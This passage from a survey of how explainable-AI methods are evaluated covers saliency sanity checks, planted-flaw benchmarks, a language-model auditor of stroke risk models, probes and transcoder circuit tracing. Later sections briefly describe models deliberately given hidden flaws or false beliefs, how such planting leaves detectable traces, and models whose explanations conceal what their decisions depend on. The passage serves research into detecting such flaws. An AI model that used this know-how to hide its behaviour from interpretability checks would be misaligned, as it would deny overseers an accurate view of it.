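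*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that people accept human explanations as a standard for a model's explanations because they treat explaining as another prediction task. Human labels are a sensible standard for a model that labels photographs, because the aim is to reproduce human judgment. But an explanation has to describe the model's own process, which may not resemble a person's. The paper's main concern is convincing explanations of wrong outputs, which encourage people to accept the errors. It cites an experiment in which such explanations increased law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

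Annotations can still be useful for judging the model. If other evidence has shown that an attribution is faithful, poor overlap with the radiologist's outline suggests that the classifier relies on the wrong part of the scan. Without that evidence, the classifier could be good and the poor overlap could be due to a bad attribution.

### Randomised parameters

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a check that needs neither labels nor annotations. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting from the output end, and tested whether the attribution maps changed. A map that stays the same cannot describe anything the network has learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks. Maps from simple gradients changed as they should, but those from a method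 called guided backpropagation barely did. Such maps can look convincing because they trace the edges of objects, which an edge detector also does without using the network.

This is a kind of discriminant test, with the randomised network as the control. It also applies Borsboom's condition that a measure should change when the thing it measures changes. But a randomised network is a very weak control, since it has lost almost all its accuracy. An attribution could easily differ between the trained and randomised networks and still look the same for two accurate networks that rely on different features.

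Critics have questioned what passing or failing the check can establish. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some failures reflect the task more than the method. If an image contains only the object to be recognised, an attribution method has little else to highlight, so its maps for different networks will look alike. Their experiments on specially designed tasks supported this.

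*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) raises two further objections. When only the later layers are random, strong signals from the earlier layers still tend to have a large effect on the output, so a correct attribution should change only partly. Maps of pure noise also do well on the check, because they change completely each time. A changed map is therefore weak evidence in favour of a method, though an unchanged one is still a reason to investigate it.

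### What a complete attribution leaves undetermined

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) showed that some limits of feature attribution do not depend on how anyone tests it. The results cover methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

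Suppose two models predict a patient's risk from a single feature, weight (x), scaled so that the reference patient is at 0 and the patient in question is at 1. One model calculates risk as x, and the other as 3x − 2x². Both give 0 for the reference patient and 1 for this one, so any complete method must give weight a score of 1 in both models. But near x = 1, losing a little weight lowers the predicted risk in the first model and raises it in the second, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether to advise the patient to lose weight.

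Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for flexible model classes, including neural networks, using such an attribution to infer how a model behaves near a given input may be no better than guessing. This is a worst-case result and does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. It also does not apply to simpler classes such as linear models, where a feature's weight can be calculated from its score and its distance from the reference.

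They recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. Running the two risk models at a slightly lower weight would answer the question immediately. A high score on a deletion test would not answer it, because deletion moves a feature all the way to its reference value and doesn't show how the model responds to small changes.

### Attributions without access to the model

Sometimes nobody outside a company can query its model. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) try to estimate Shapley values then from a table of cases and the model's outputs. They trained a network on many artificial datasets for which they could calculate Shapley values, so that it learned which attributions typically accompany a given pattern of inputs and outputs. The network then estimates attributions for a new dataset without running the explained model.

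ExplainerPFN was tested on 11 datasets, with random forests as the explained models. The correlation between its estimates and the forests' actual SHAP values ranged from 0.098 to 0.897, with a median of 0.443. It did worse on datasets with more features. On census data about health insurance, where the correlation was 0.32, it usually got the direction of each feature's effect right but greatly overestimated the importance of age.

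In one of the best results, ExplainerPFN never queried the forest, yet its attributions correlated at almost 0.9 with the forest's own. The same correlation from a new attribution method on that dataset would therefore be weak evidence that the method can detect what is particular to a model. Evaluators could use ExplainerPFN as a baseline, just as the word-overlap rule was used as a baseline for finding GPT-4o's most influential sentence.

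Fonseca and Stoyanovich state that models with identical outputs can have different Shapley values, and that their method therefore aims to be true to the data. This limits one use they suggest, checking whether a proprietary model discriminates by race or gender. If two lending models agree on every applicant in a table but only one uses gender, ExplainerPFN will produce the same attributions for both.

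## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known

ExplainerPFN could check its attributions because it had access to the forests. More often there is nothing to check an explanation against. Some researchers therefore build or alter a model so that they know in advance what its outputs are based on, then test whether the explanation reports it. The hospital's analysts could copy the forest, alter the copy to lower the predicted risk of every patient over 80 by a fixed amount, and give it to a colleague who doesn't know about the change. If the colleague's explanation leaves out the change, it is wrong, even if it predicts the copy's other outputs well.

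### The rule behind the labels or the basis of the outputs

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "the correct explanation": the process that generated the labels, and the features that influence the model's output. Choosing between these meanings also means choosing between accuracy and agreement.

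Moustafa, in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, treats the rule that generates the labels as the correct explanation. Moustafa generates tables with 48 features, labels each row by a stored rule that involves only some of them, and trains a standard model on the result. An explanation scores well if it names the features in the rule. The benchmark deliberately includes datasets on which the model performs badly because it has not fully learned the rule. On those datasets, an explanation that correctly reports what the model did learn loses points.

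Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the correct answer from the model instead. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds made of parts such as beaks and wings, and define the importance of part j as

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the model's output. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing one doesn't create an unfamiliar input, as it does in ordinary deletion tests. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the design to silhouettes, time series and tables, and report significant limitations in nine widely used attribution methods. Their time-series classifier was not very good, with an F1 score (a summary of precision and recall) of 0.63. That does not weaken the test, because the standard is how the classifier responds, right or wrong.

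Removing one part at a time can still give the wrong answer. If either of two parts is enough to produce an output, removing only one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar objection to deletion tests.

### Models simple enough to read

Another approach is to test explanation methods on transparent models, whose important features can be read directly from the model. In *Through the looking glass*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) trained 35 such models on 14 datasets. The models included decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each feature separately. The researchers compared the most important features in each model with those chosen by four explanation methods. Precision is the share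 of the chosen features that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct features that the method chose. The table shows the results for models that predict income from census data. LIME explains a single output by fitting a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on similar cases.

| Explained model | LIME precision | LIME recall | SHAP precision | SHAP recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
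| Logistic regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Both methods are meant to work for any model, but LIME was perfect on the logistic regression and poor on naive Bayes, while SHAP did better on naive Bayes than on the regression. Someone who has only a proprietary model's outputs may not know what type of model it is, and so may not know which method to trust.

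Some of the low scores reflect how Velmurugan and colleagues defined the correct answer. For a regression, they counted only the features with the largest weights as correct, but SHAP rightly assigns almost no importance to a heavily weighted feature whose value is average. They also kept only the features whose attribution scores fell within the top 5% of the range. This often leaves one or two features, while a path through a decision tree may involve many more, so low recall is almost inevitable.

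Velmurugan and colleagues tested ACV, a method that fits a random forest to the explained model's outputs and derives its explanations from that surrogate. They tuned the surrogate until it matched those outputs relatively well, but ACV's precision and recall were still both 0.00 on three of the seven linear regressions. They conclude that the surrogate matched the model's outputs without relying on the same features. However, ACV sometimes finds no set of features that meets its own threshold, and these cases also lowered its scores.

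Researchers can also build a model with a known explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes methods that compile a short program into a network's weights or train a network to follow a chosen explanation. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each has a single known behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. These networks work like the unit tests that programmers use to check one function at a time.

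A test on one of these networks revealed a fault in explanation software. Some of the network's inputs had no effect on its output, so a good attribution method should have assigned them very little importance. The version of DeepLIFT, an attribution method, in the popular Captum library had an average error of 62.9 on this test. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied a normalisation step as the method's inventors had recommended. Without knowing the correct answer, a user could easily have mistaken the software's fault for a property of the network.

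### Planted signals in images and text

Large image classifiers are too complex to write by hand, so researchers alter the training data instead. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, so it had learned to use them. A good heat map should highlight the background.

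They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that marked only the background, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done well in the retraining tests of Hooker and colleagues, scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second mask, which weighted the background by the attribution for the same background without an animal. Because the second mask is partly based on an attribution, a high score may show only that the method is consistent with itself.

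Other faults were harder to see. When Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images closely resembled maps from a network trained with the right labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. The researchers also asked 54 people to decide, with the help of attributions, whether a company should sell various dog-breed classifiers. Participants firmly rejected classifiers that made obvious mistakes, but mostly because of the predicted breeds rather than the attributions. They were less sure about the classifier that relied on backgrounds, and some recommended it.

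The correct answer in the bird and dog experiment was less certain than it seemed. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on that dataset could be highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone, or on both together. A network that is accurate on the backgrounds alone may still use the animals, so a heat map that highlights a dog could be right. Zhou and colleagues make a related criticism of *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), an earlier benchmark that compares attributions between pairs of models trained to give a feature different importance.

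Their solution was to make the original image useless for predicting the label. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so no classifier that uses only the original features can have an expected accuracy above

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

With r at 0.5, this limit is 50%. They then add a signal, such as a watermark, to every image with a positive new label. A classifier that is 95% accurate on enough test images must be using the signal, because it could not be that accurate any other way. In this case, accuracy against the labels is good evidence of what the model relies on.

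Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, using five kinds of signal: watermarks, blur, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. For the 70% of networks that were over 95% accurate, they calculated the share of total attribution that fell on the altered part of the image, which should have been close to 100%. The best method, SHAP, averaged 69%, but the altered part covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. Attributions also detected a watermark more easily than its absence, although a network can use that absence to choose the other class.

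The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and "a" in the negative ones. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than an even spread would give them. Models that select a few words and predict from those alone did much better. But when only half of each review contained informative articles, these models sometimes also selected uninformative articles from the other half.

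Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone relies on an explanation. Developers would train models that must use a known feature, apply the planned explanation method to those models, and check that it highlights the feature.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. To check whether each network relied on the added signal, they inserted it into images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the network's answer changed to the class trained with the signal. They classed a network as relying on the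 signal if its answer changed more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate was below 10% for every signal.

Only one network in each pair relies on the tag, so we can compare the two to see whether a method's maps distinguish them. All the images contain the tag. The table gives the similarity between each method's maps and a mask that marks only the tag.

| Attribution method | Bone age: relies on tag | Bone age: normal | Dog breeds: relies on tag | Dog breeds: normal |
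|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation has the highest scores for networks that rely on the tag, but it also highlights the tag most strongly in networks that don't. For dog breeds, the gradient method matches the mask better when the network ignores the tag. Someone who tested these methods only on flawed networks would conclude that they detect the flaw, when they are largely highlighting a conspicuous object.

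Adebayo and colleagues warned only some of their 200 participants about possible spurious signals. Participants who weren't warned gave the flawed model a median recommendation of 3 out of 5 with any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 with none. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only those who used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user specifies, so the user has to suspect a particular signal before testing for it.

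*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may detect unknown signals after all, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do so. Even so, showing that explanations of flawed and normal models differ would not be enough for a hospital that has no normal model to compare with its flawed one.

All these experiments concern accidental faults. As Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2020, attributions can also be manipulated, and researchers have built models whose explanations looked sound while their decisions depended on factors the explanations did not show.

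### A blinded audit of stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in models trained on real patient data and scored faithfulness separately from truth. They used the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 clinical facts about each of 19,435 patients at the start of treatment. With data from the 11,749 earlier patients, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (a sum of readable curves and pairwise interactions), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They trained one model of each type to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months, which gave eight clean models.

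They then made three flawed copies of each, by adding a function δ to the model's output:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

Here f is the log-odds, the logarithm of the predicted probability divided by one minus that probability. In one copy, δ was −1.0 for a subgroup, such as women with a severe type of stroke, which would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. In another, the output jumped by 1.0, up or down, at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The remaining copy reversed an established risk factor:

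δ(x) = −2(f(x) − f(x_ref))

where x_ref is the same patient with that factor set to a reference value. If atrial fibrillation added 0.4 to the log-odds in the clean model, it now subtracted 0.4.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run code to get the audited model's predictions for invented patients, but it could not see the model's weights or the patient records. It audited each of the 32 models three times, for a total of 96 runs. In the prompt, Liu and Yang didn't mention planted flaws, but they did ask for problems of the three kinds they had planted. Each reply had to include a surrogate formula, a list of problems, and a list of unexpected relationships, all in a form that a program could check.

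Before any run, Liu and Yang set the judging rules and fixed a leak in which the tool's error messages revealed the code that added the flaws. Afterwards, they checked the tool calls from these runs and found no attempt to look inside the tool or the model.

The surrogates were judged only by how well they reproduced the audited models' outputs, not against patient outcomes. The language model's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a formula fitted by an analyst. Their median length was 128 terms, too many for a clinician to take in at a glance, compared with the analyst's 42. Some of their advantage may come from this extra length.

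An explanation could also agree closely with a model and still miss a flaw. The analyst's formula used smooth curves and only two interactions, so it could not exactly reproduce a sudden step or most of the planted subgroups. Yet its R² was at least 0.968 for every version of the logistic regression, flawed or clean.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. To count as a find, a reported step had to be in the right direction and close to the planted one, and a reported subgroup had to overlap sufficiently with the planted subgroup. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result rests on 24 models, and the auditor found the flaw in 23 of them. The 95% confidence interval is therefore wide, from 80% to 99%. The auditor missed the smallest reversal, which was of a factor with an average effect of 0.29 in the clean model. The other reversed effects ranged from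 0.44 to 1.75.

Liu and Yang also wrote a simple program for comparison, and it found all 24 flaws. It had an advantage because they designed it to search for these three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. A hospital worried about a specific kind of flaw may therefore not need a language model to look for it.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Of its 1,132 reports, a program could check 1,089, and 655 of these (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step or subgroup generally had to change the model's average output by at least 0.25, while many reports described smaller or more local effects. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures into three groups:

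| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: present for at least 5% of patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports described small steps that were really there, especially in the boosted trees and boosting machines, whose outputs consist of steps. The 60% therefore does not measure how often reports described something absent from the model. But Liu and Yang chose these categories after the fact, so the 15% is less reliable than it would be if they had set the rule in advance.

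A more serious difficulty is that someone who doesn't already know whether a model is flawed can't trust the first problem the auditor lists without testing it, which takes only more queries to the model. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. The first problem passed the check in only six of those 21 runs, and in 11 the check did not find it in the model at all. When the auditor found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 runs, which suggests that a user could concentrate on the top of the list.

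Liu and Yang used the other criterion for the unexpected relationships, testing whether each one held among the 7,686 patients who joined the trial later, after adjusting for the other recorded facts. Of the 601 relationships from the clean models that were not already established, 68 (11%) held. Liu and Yang compared these with relationships from a statistical scan of the training data, the strongest interactions in each model, and random pairs of inputs. They then repeated the comparison after discarding any relationship that did not hold among the earlier patients.

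| Source of relationships | Proposed | Held in later patients | Left after check on earlier patients | Of these, held in later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 601 | 68 (11%) | 103 | 34 (33%) |
| Statistical scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 82 | 25 (30%) |
| Model's strongest interactions | 348 | 35 (10%) | 79 | 18 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |

The scan's 28% is not directly comparable with the language model's 11%, because the scan produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates. After the check on earlier patients, the two did about equally well. They also found mostly the same relationships. The scan had found 16 of the 19 language model relationships that survived both tests, counting each relationship once per outcome.

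A relationship that fails in later patients may still describe the model correctly, because the model may have learned noise from the earlier patients. The 11% is therefore not evidence that the auditor misread the models, and the R² of 0.976 is not evidence of any discovery about strokes. If Liu and Yang had combined the two measures into one score for explanation quality, an auditor could have raised its score by leaving out the false patterns a model had learned.

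### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The flaws that Liu and Yang planted were large, had sharp boundaries and were of kinds named in the prompt. A natural flaw may be small, gradual and of a kind that nobody thought to ask about. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what the auditor would find without being told what kinds of problem to look for. They also used only one dataset, from a much-analysed public trial that the language model may have known about.

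Liu and Yang's earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tested language models on networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. With a calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. The tasks differed, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the large contrast with the clean stroke models suggests that the setting matters. Models trained on real patients contain many small irregularities, which an auditor can mistake for flaws or report as flaws when they hardly matter.

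The simulated study also included a more natural flaw. Liu and Yang trained one network on records that omitted some of the deaths in a subgroup, so the network learned the bias from its data instead of having it added to its output. The auditor found the subgroup in all six runs. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single network.

An explanation method can also look worse or better on a planted behaviour than on a learned one. Lee and colleagues compared their handwritten networks with networks that had learned the same tasks from data. For features that cancel each other, the average error of integrated gradients was 0.175 on the handwritten networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. They suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so the gradients are less likely to vanish. On a test of sudden changes in gradient, the instability score of one version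 of LIME was about 2 for the handwritten networks and 55 for the trained ones. Some of the difference may also arise because the trained networks had not learned the intended behaviour perfectly.

Planting a flaw in a language model can leave traces that make the flaw too easy to find. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied models trained on generated documents to believe false facts. Asking such a model whether it had any surprising beliefs effectively revealed the false fact, because the training documents had tended to present it as surprising. An auditor who found the fact this way would have given little evidence of being able to find a belief that the model had picked up in ordinary training.

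*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checks for such traces in model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. One check trains a classifier to distinguish the altered model's written reasoning on ordinary mathematics problems from the original model's. If the classifier is only 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing, the alteration left no detectable trace in that reasoning. Another tests for signs of the planted behaviour in the model's internal activity on unrelated text. A planted flaw that passes both checks is harder to spot by accident, but passing doesn't make it the kind of flaw that would arise naturally.

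*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that results from such experiments might not transfer to real use, and called for a varied collection of altered datasets and faulty models. For the hospital, a useful collection would contain flaws of different sizes, including some introduced through the patient records and some of kinds the auditor hasn't been told about. It would also need unaltered copies of the forest, since only those can show how often the auditor reports a serious flaw that isn't there. If the auditor misses large flaws in this collection, the hospital has good reason not to rely on it for small ones. If the auditor finds every flaw, the hospital can expect it to catch flaws of the planted kinds down to the size of the smallest one planted.

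## Explanations of a network's internal workings

The language model that audited the stroke models could query them but had no access to their weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's weights to look inside it for the steps between input and output. Their explanations name parts of the network and describe what each part does. Evaluators of these explanations must also choose between accuracy and agreement, although this choice is sometimes unclear from the names of the scores.

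### What a probe's accuracy shows

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small model trained to read some property from these activations. Suppose the hospital also has a neural network for diabetes risk, and its analysts train a probe that reads a patient's age group from the second layer with 99% accuracy. This shows that the second layer contains information about age, but not that the network uses it. Age is one of the inputs, so the information may pass through the early layers without affecting the output.

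A probe's accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the true value of the property, here the patient's real age group. The calculation does not use the network's output, so the probe would score the same whatever the later layers did with the activations.

High accuracy may not even reveal much about the activations, because the probe can learn the task by itself. As Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out, if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they invented a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always count as an adverb.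 ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

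The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words, so the linear probe's accuracy is better evidence about ELMo. In another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate on random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

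Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were 0.6 percentage points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess the part of speech. Like the discriminant test, selectivity discounts success that has little to do with the property being tested.

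A control task accounts only for the shortcut it was designed to test. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

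Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that learned 74.48% of the random labels. This would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Activations that clearly identify each word make any word-by-word labelling easier to learn, including a random one.

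### From reading to intervening

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers remove or change it and watch the output. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, set out the calculation for activation patching, a common method. The researcher chooses a clean prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted version that does not. The model then processes the corrupted prompt, except that one component, k, gets the activation it had on the clean prompt:

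effect of k = F(corrupted prompt, with k's clean activation) − F(corrupted prompt)

Researchers can test whether a component of a network contributes to a behaviour by changing the component and measuring the effect on, for example, the model's preference for one answer over another. A large effect suggests that the component contributes to the behaviour, and a set of components that together produce a behaviour is called a circuit. Choosing what to measure also means choosing a criterion. If researchers always measure preference for the correct answer, they find components that help the model to be right. To explain an error, they have to measure preference for the wrong answer the model gave.

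The result also depends on how the researcher changes the activations. Lan and colleagues warn that corrupted prompts can push activations outside their usual range and produce spurious effects, as black pixels can in deletion tests of attributions. Researchers can remove a neuron's information by setting its activation to zero or by substituting its activation from a different input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that these two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons in a language model.

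Researchers often delete a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of activations, and conclude that the network does not need the information stored along it if the output stays the same. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that this does not test whether the network needs the information. If the hospital's network stores age along two directions, later layers can still use the second after the first is deleted. A new probe trained after the deletion could then still find age, even though a probe trained before it might not.

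### Replacement models

Patching can locate an important component without revealing what it represents. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to solve this by replacing parts of a language model with simpler ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. Such models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of every MLP layer using units that are mostly inactive. Training minimises

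reconstruction error + penalty for active units

The penalty reduces the number of units active at a time, which makes each unit easier to label from the texts that activate it. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million units, of which about 88 were active for each token (a word or part of a word).

The resulting surrogate has to match the original layer by layer as well as in its final output. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers, the surrogate's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. To leave out easy prompts, they counted only those that the original had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Because the original was right on all of these prompts, accuracy and agreement are the same number, and the 50% doesn't measure how often the surrogate reproduces the original's mistakes.

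To explain a model's output on a particular prompt, researchers have built a replacement model for that prompt, in which a transcoder imitates part of the original network. The replacement keeps the attention patterns fixed at their original values and includes error terms that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Its output therefore matches the original's exactly, however bad the transcoder is, so this agreement is no evidence for the explanation. The extent to which the output depends on the error terms is a better guide to the explanation's accuracy.

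Ameisen and colleagues scored explanations using an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active unit affects other units and the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to an error term. One representative graph scored 0.61, while a graph for the same prompt from transcoders trained separately on each layer scored 0.37. On completeness, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit, the two graphs scored 0.80 and 0.78. Researchers also prune the graphs to make them readable, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

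Error terms can dominate the graph on the inputs that matter most for safety. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, which hides other steps. When asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, but the graph did not show how it had identified 1945 as the right answer.

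### Testing the graphs on the original model

An attribution graph describes a corrected replacement model, not the original, so Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by intervening in the original. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the answer's size. Reversing the internal units for the 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the rest. By the same reasoning, reversing the units for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that only the last digit would change, but not always what it would become.

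Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one unit on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first unit from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer.

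Ameisen and colleagues used more lenient interventions in their case studies. They usually changed several units at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the range of layers where the effect was largest. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level but have substantial room for improvement.

### The same outputs from a different mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can match a model's outputs and still get its mechanism wrong. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one separately. Olah trained a transcoder on its inputs and outputs, but made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a unit that recognised and reproduced this whole pattern, which the original model does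 not have. It learned this unit because the sparsity penalty is lower when the repeated input activates one unit instead of three.

Suppose that, near the repeated input, this unit computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and adds the result to each of the first three outputs, while the other units stay inactive. For the input (1, 1, 1), both models return (1, 1, 1). If x₁ falls to 0.8, the original returns (0.8, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). A test on the original data would never reveal the difference, while a small intervention does so immediately.

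As a remedy, Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the original model's Jacobian, which records how much each output responds to a small change in each input. Doing so removed the memorised unit, although some of the other units remained slightly mixed. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and expects that an exact match may be undesirable in real networks, where several concepts can share the same neurons.

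Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the number of steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaces a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that produce the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties favour this replacement. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible example in a real model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a seven-step chain consisting only of units for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to units in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the model builds up the concept in stages.

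### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Differences in mechanism matter most on inputs unlike those used to build the simplified model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this with small language models trained on sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open.

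Friedman and colleagues simplified a model by keeping only four dimensions of the numbers that determine the second layer's attention. On bracket patterns seen in training, the simplified version's predictions agreed with the original's close to 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

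Friedman and colleagues found the opposite effect when they made the second layer attend only to the bracket with the highest attention score. This simplified version matched the original closely except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version was slightly better. A safety reviewer relying on the simplified version would miss a limitation of the original, as Bewley warned of surrogates that generalise better than the model.

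The gap also appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. One attention head seemed to help copy words that appeared earlier. Simplifying it reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for other programming languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. These comparisons included only characters that the original model had predicted correctly, so they too leave out its mistakes.

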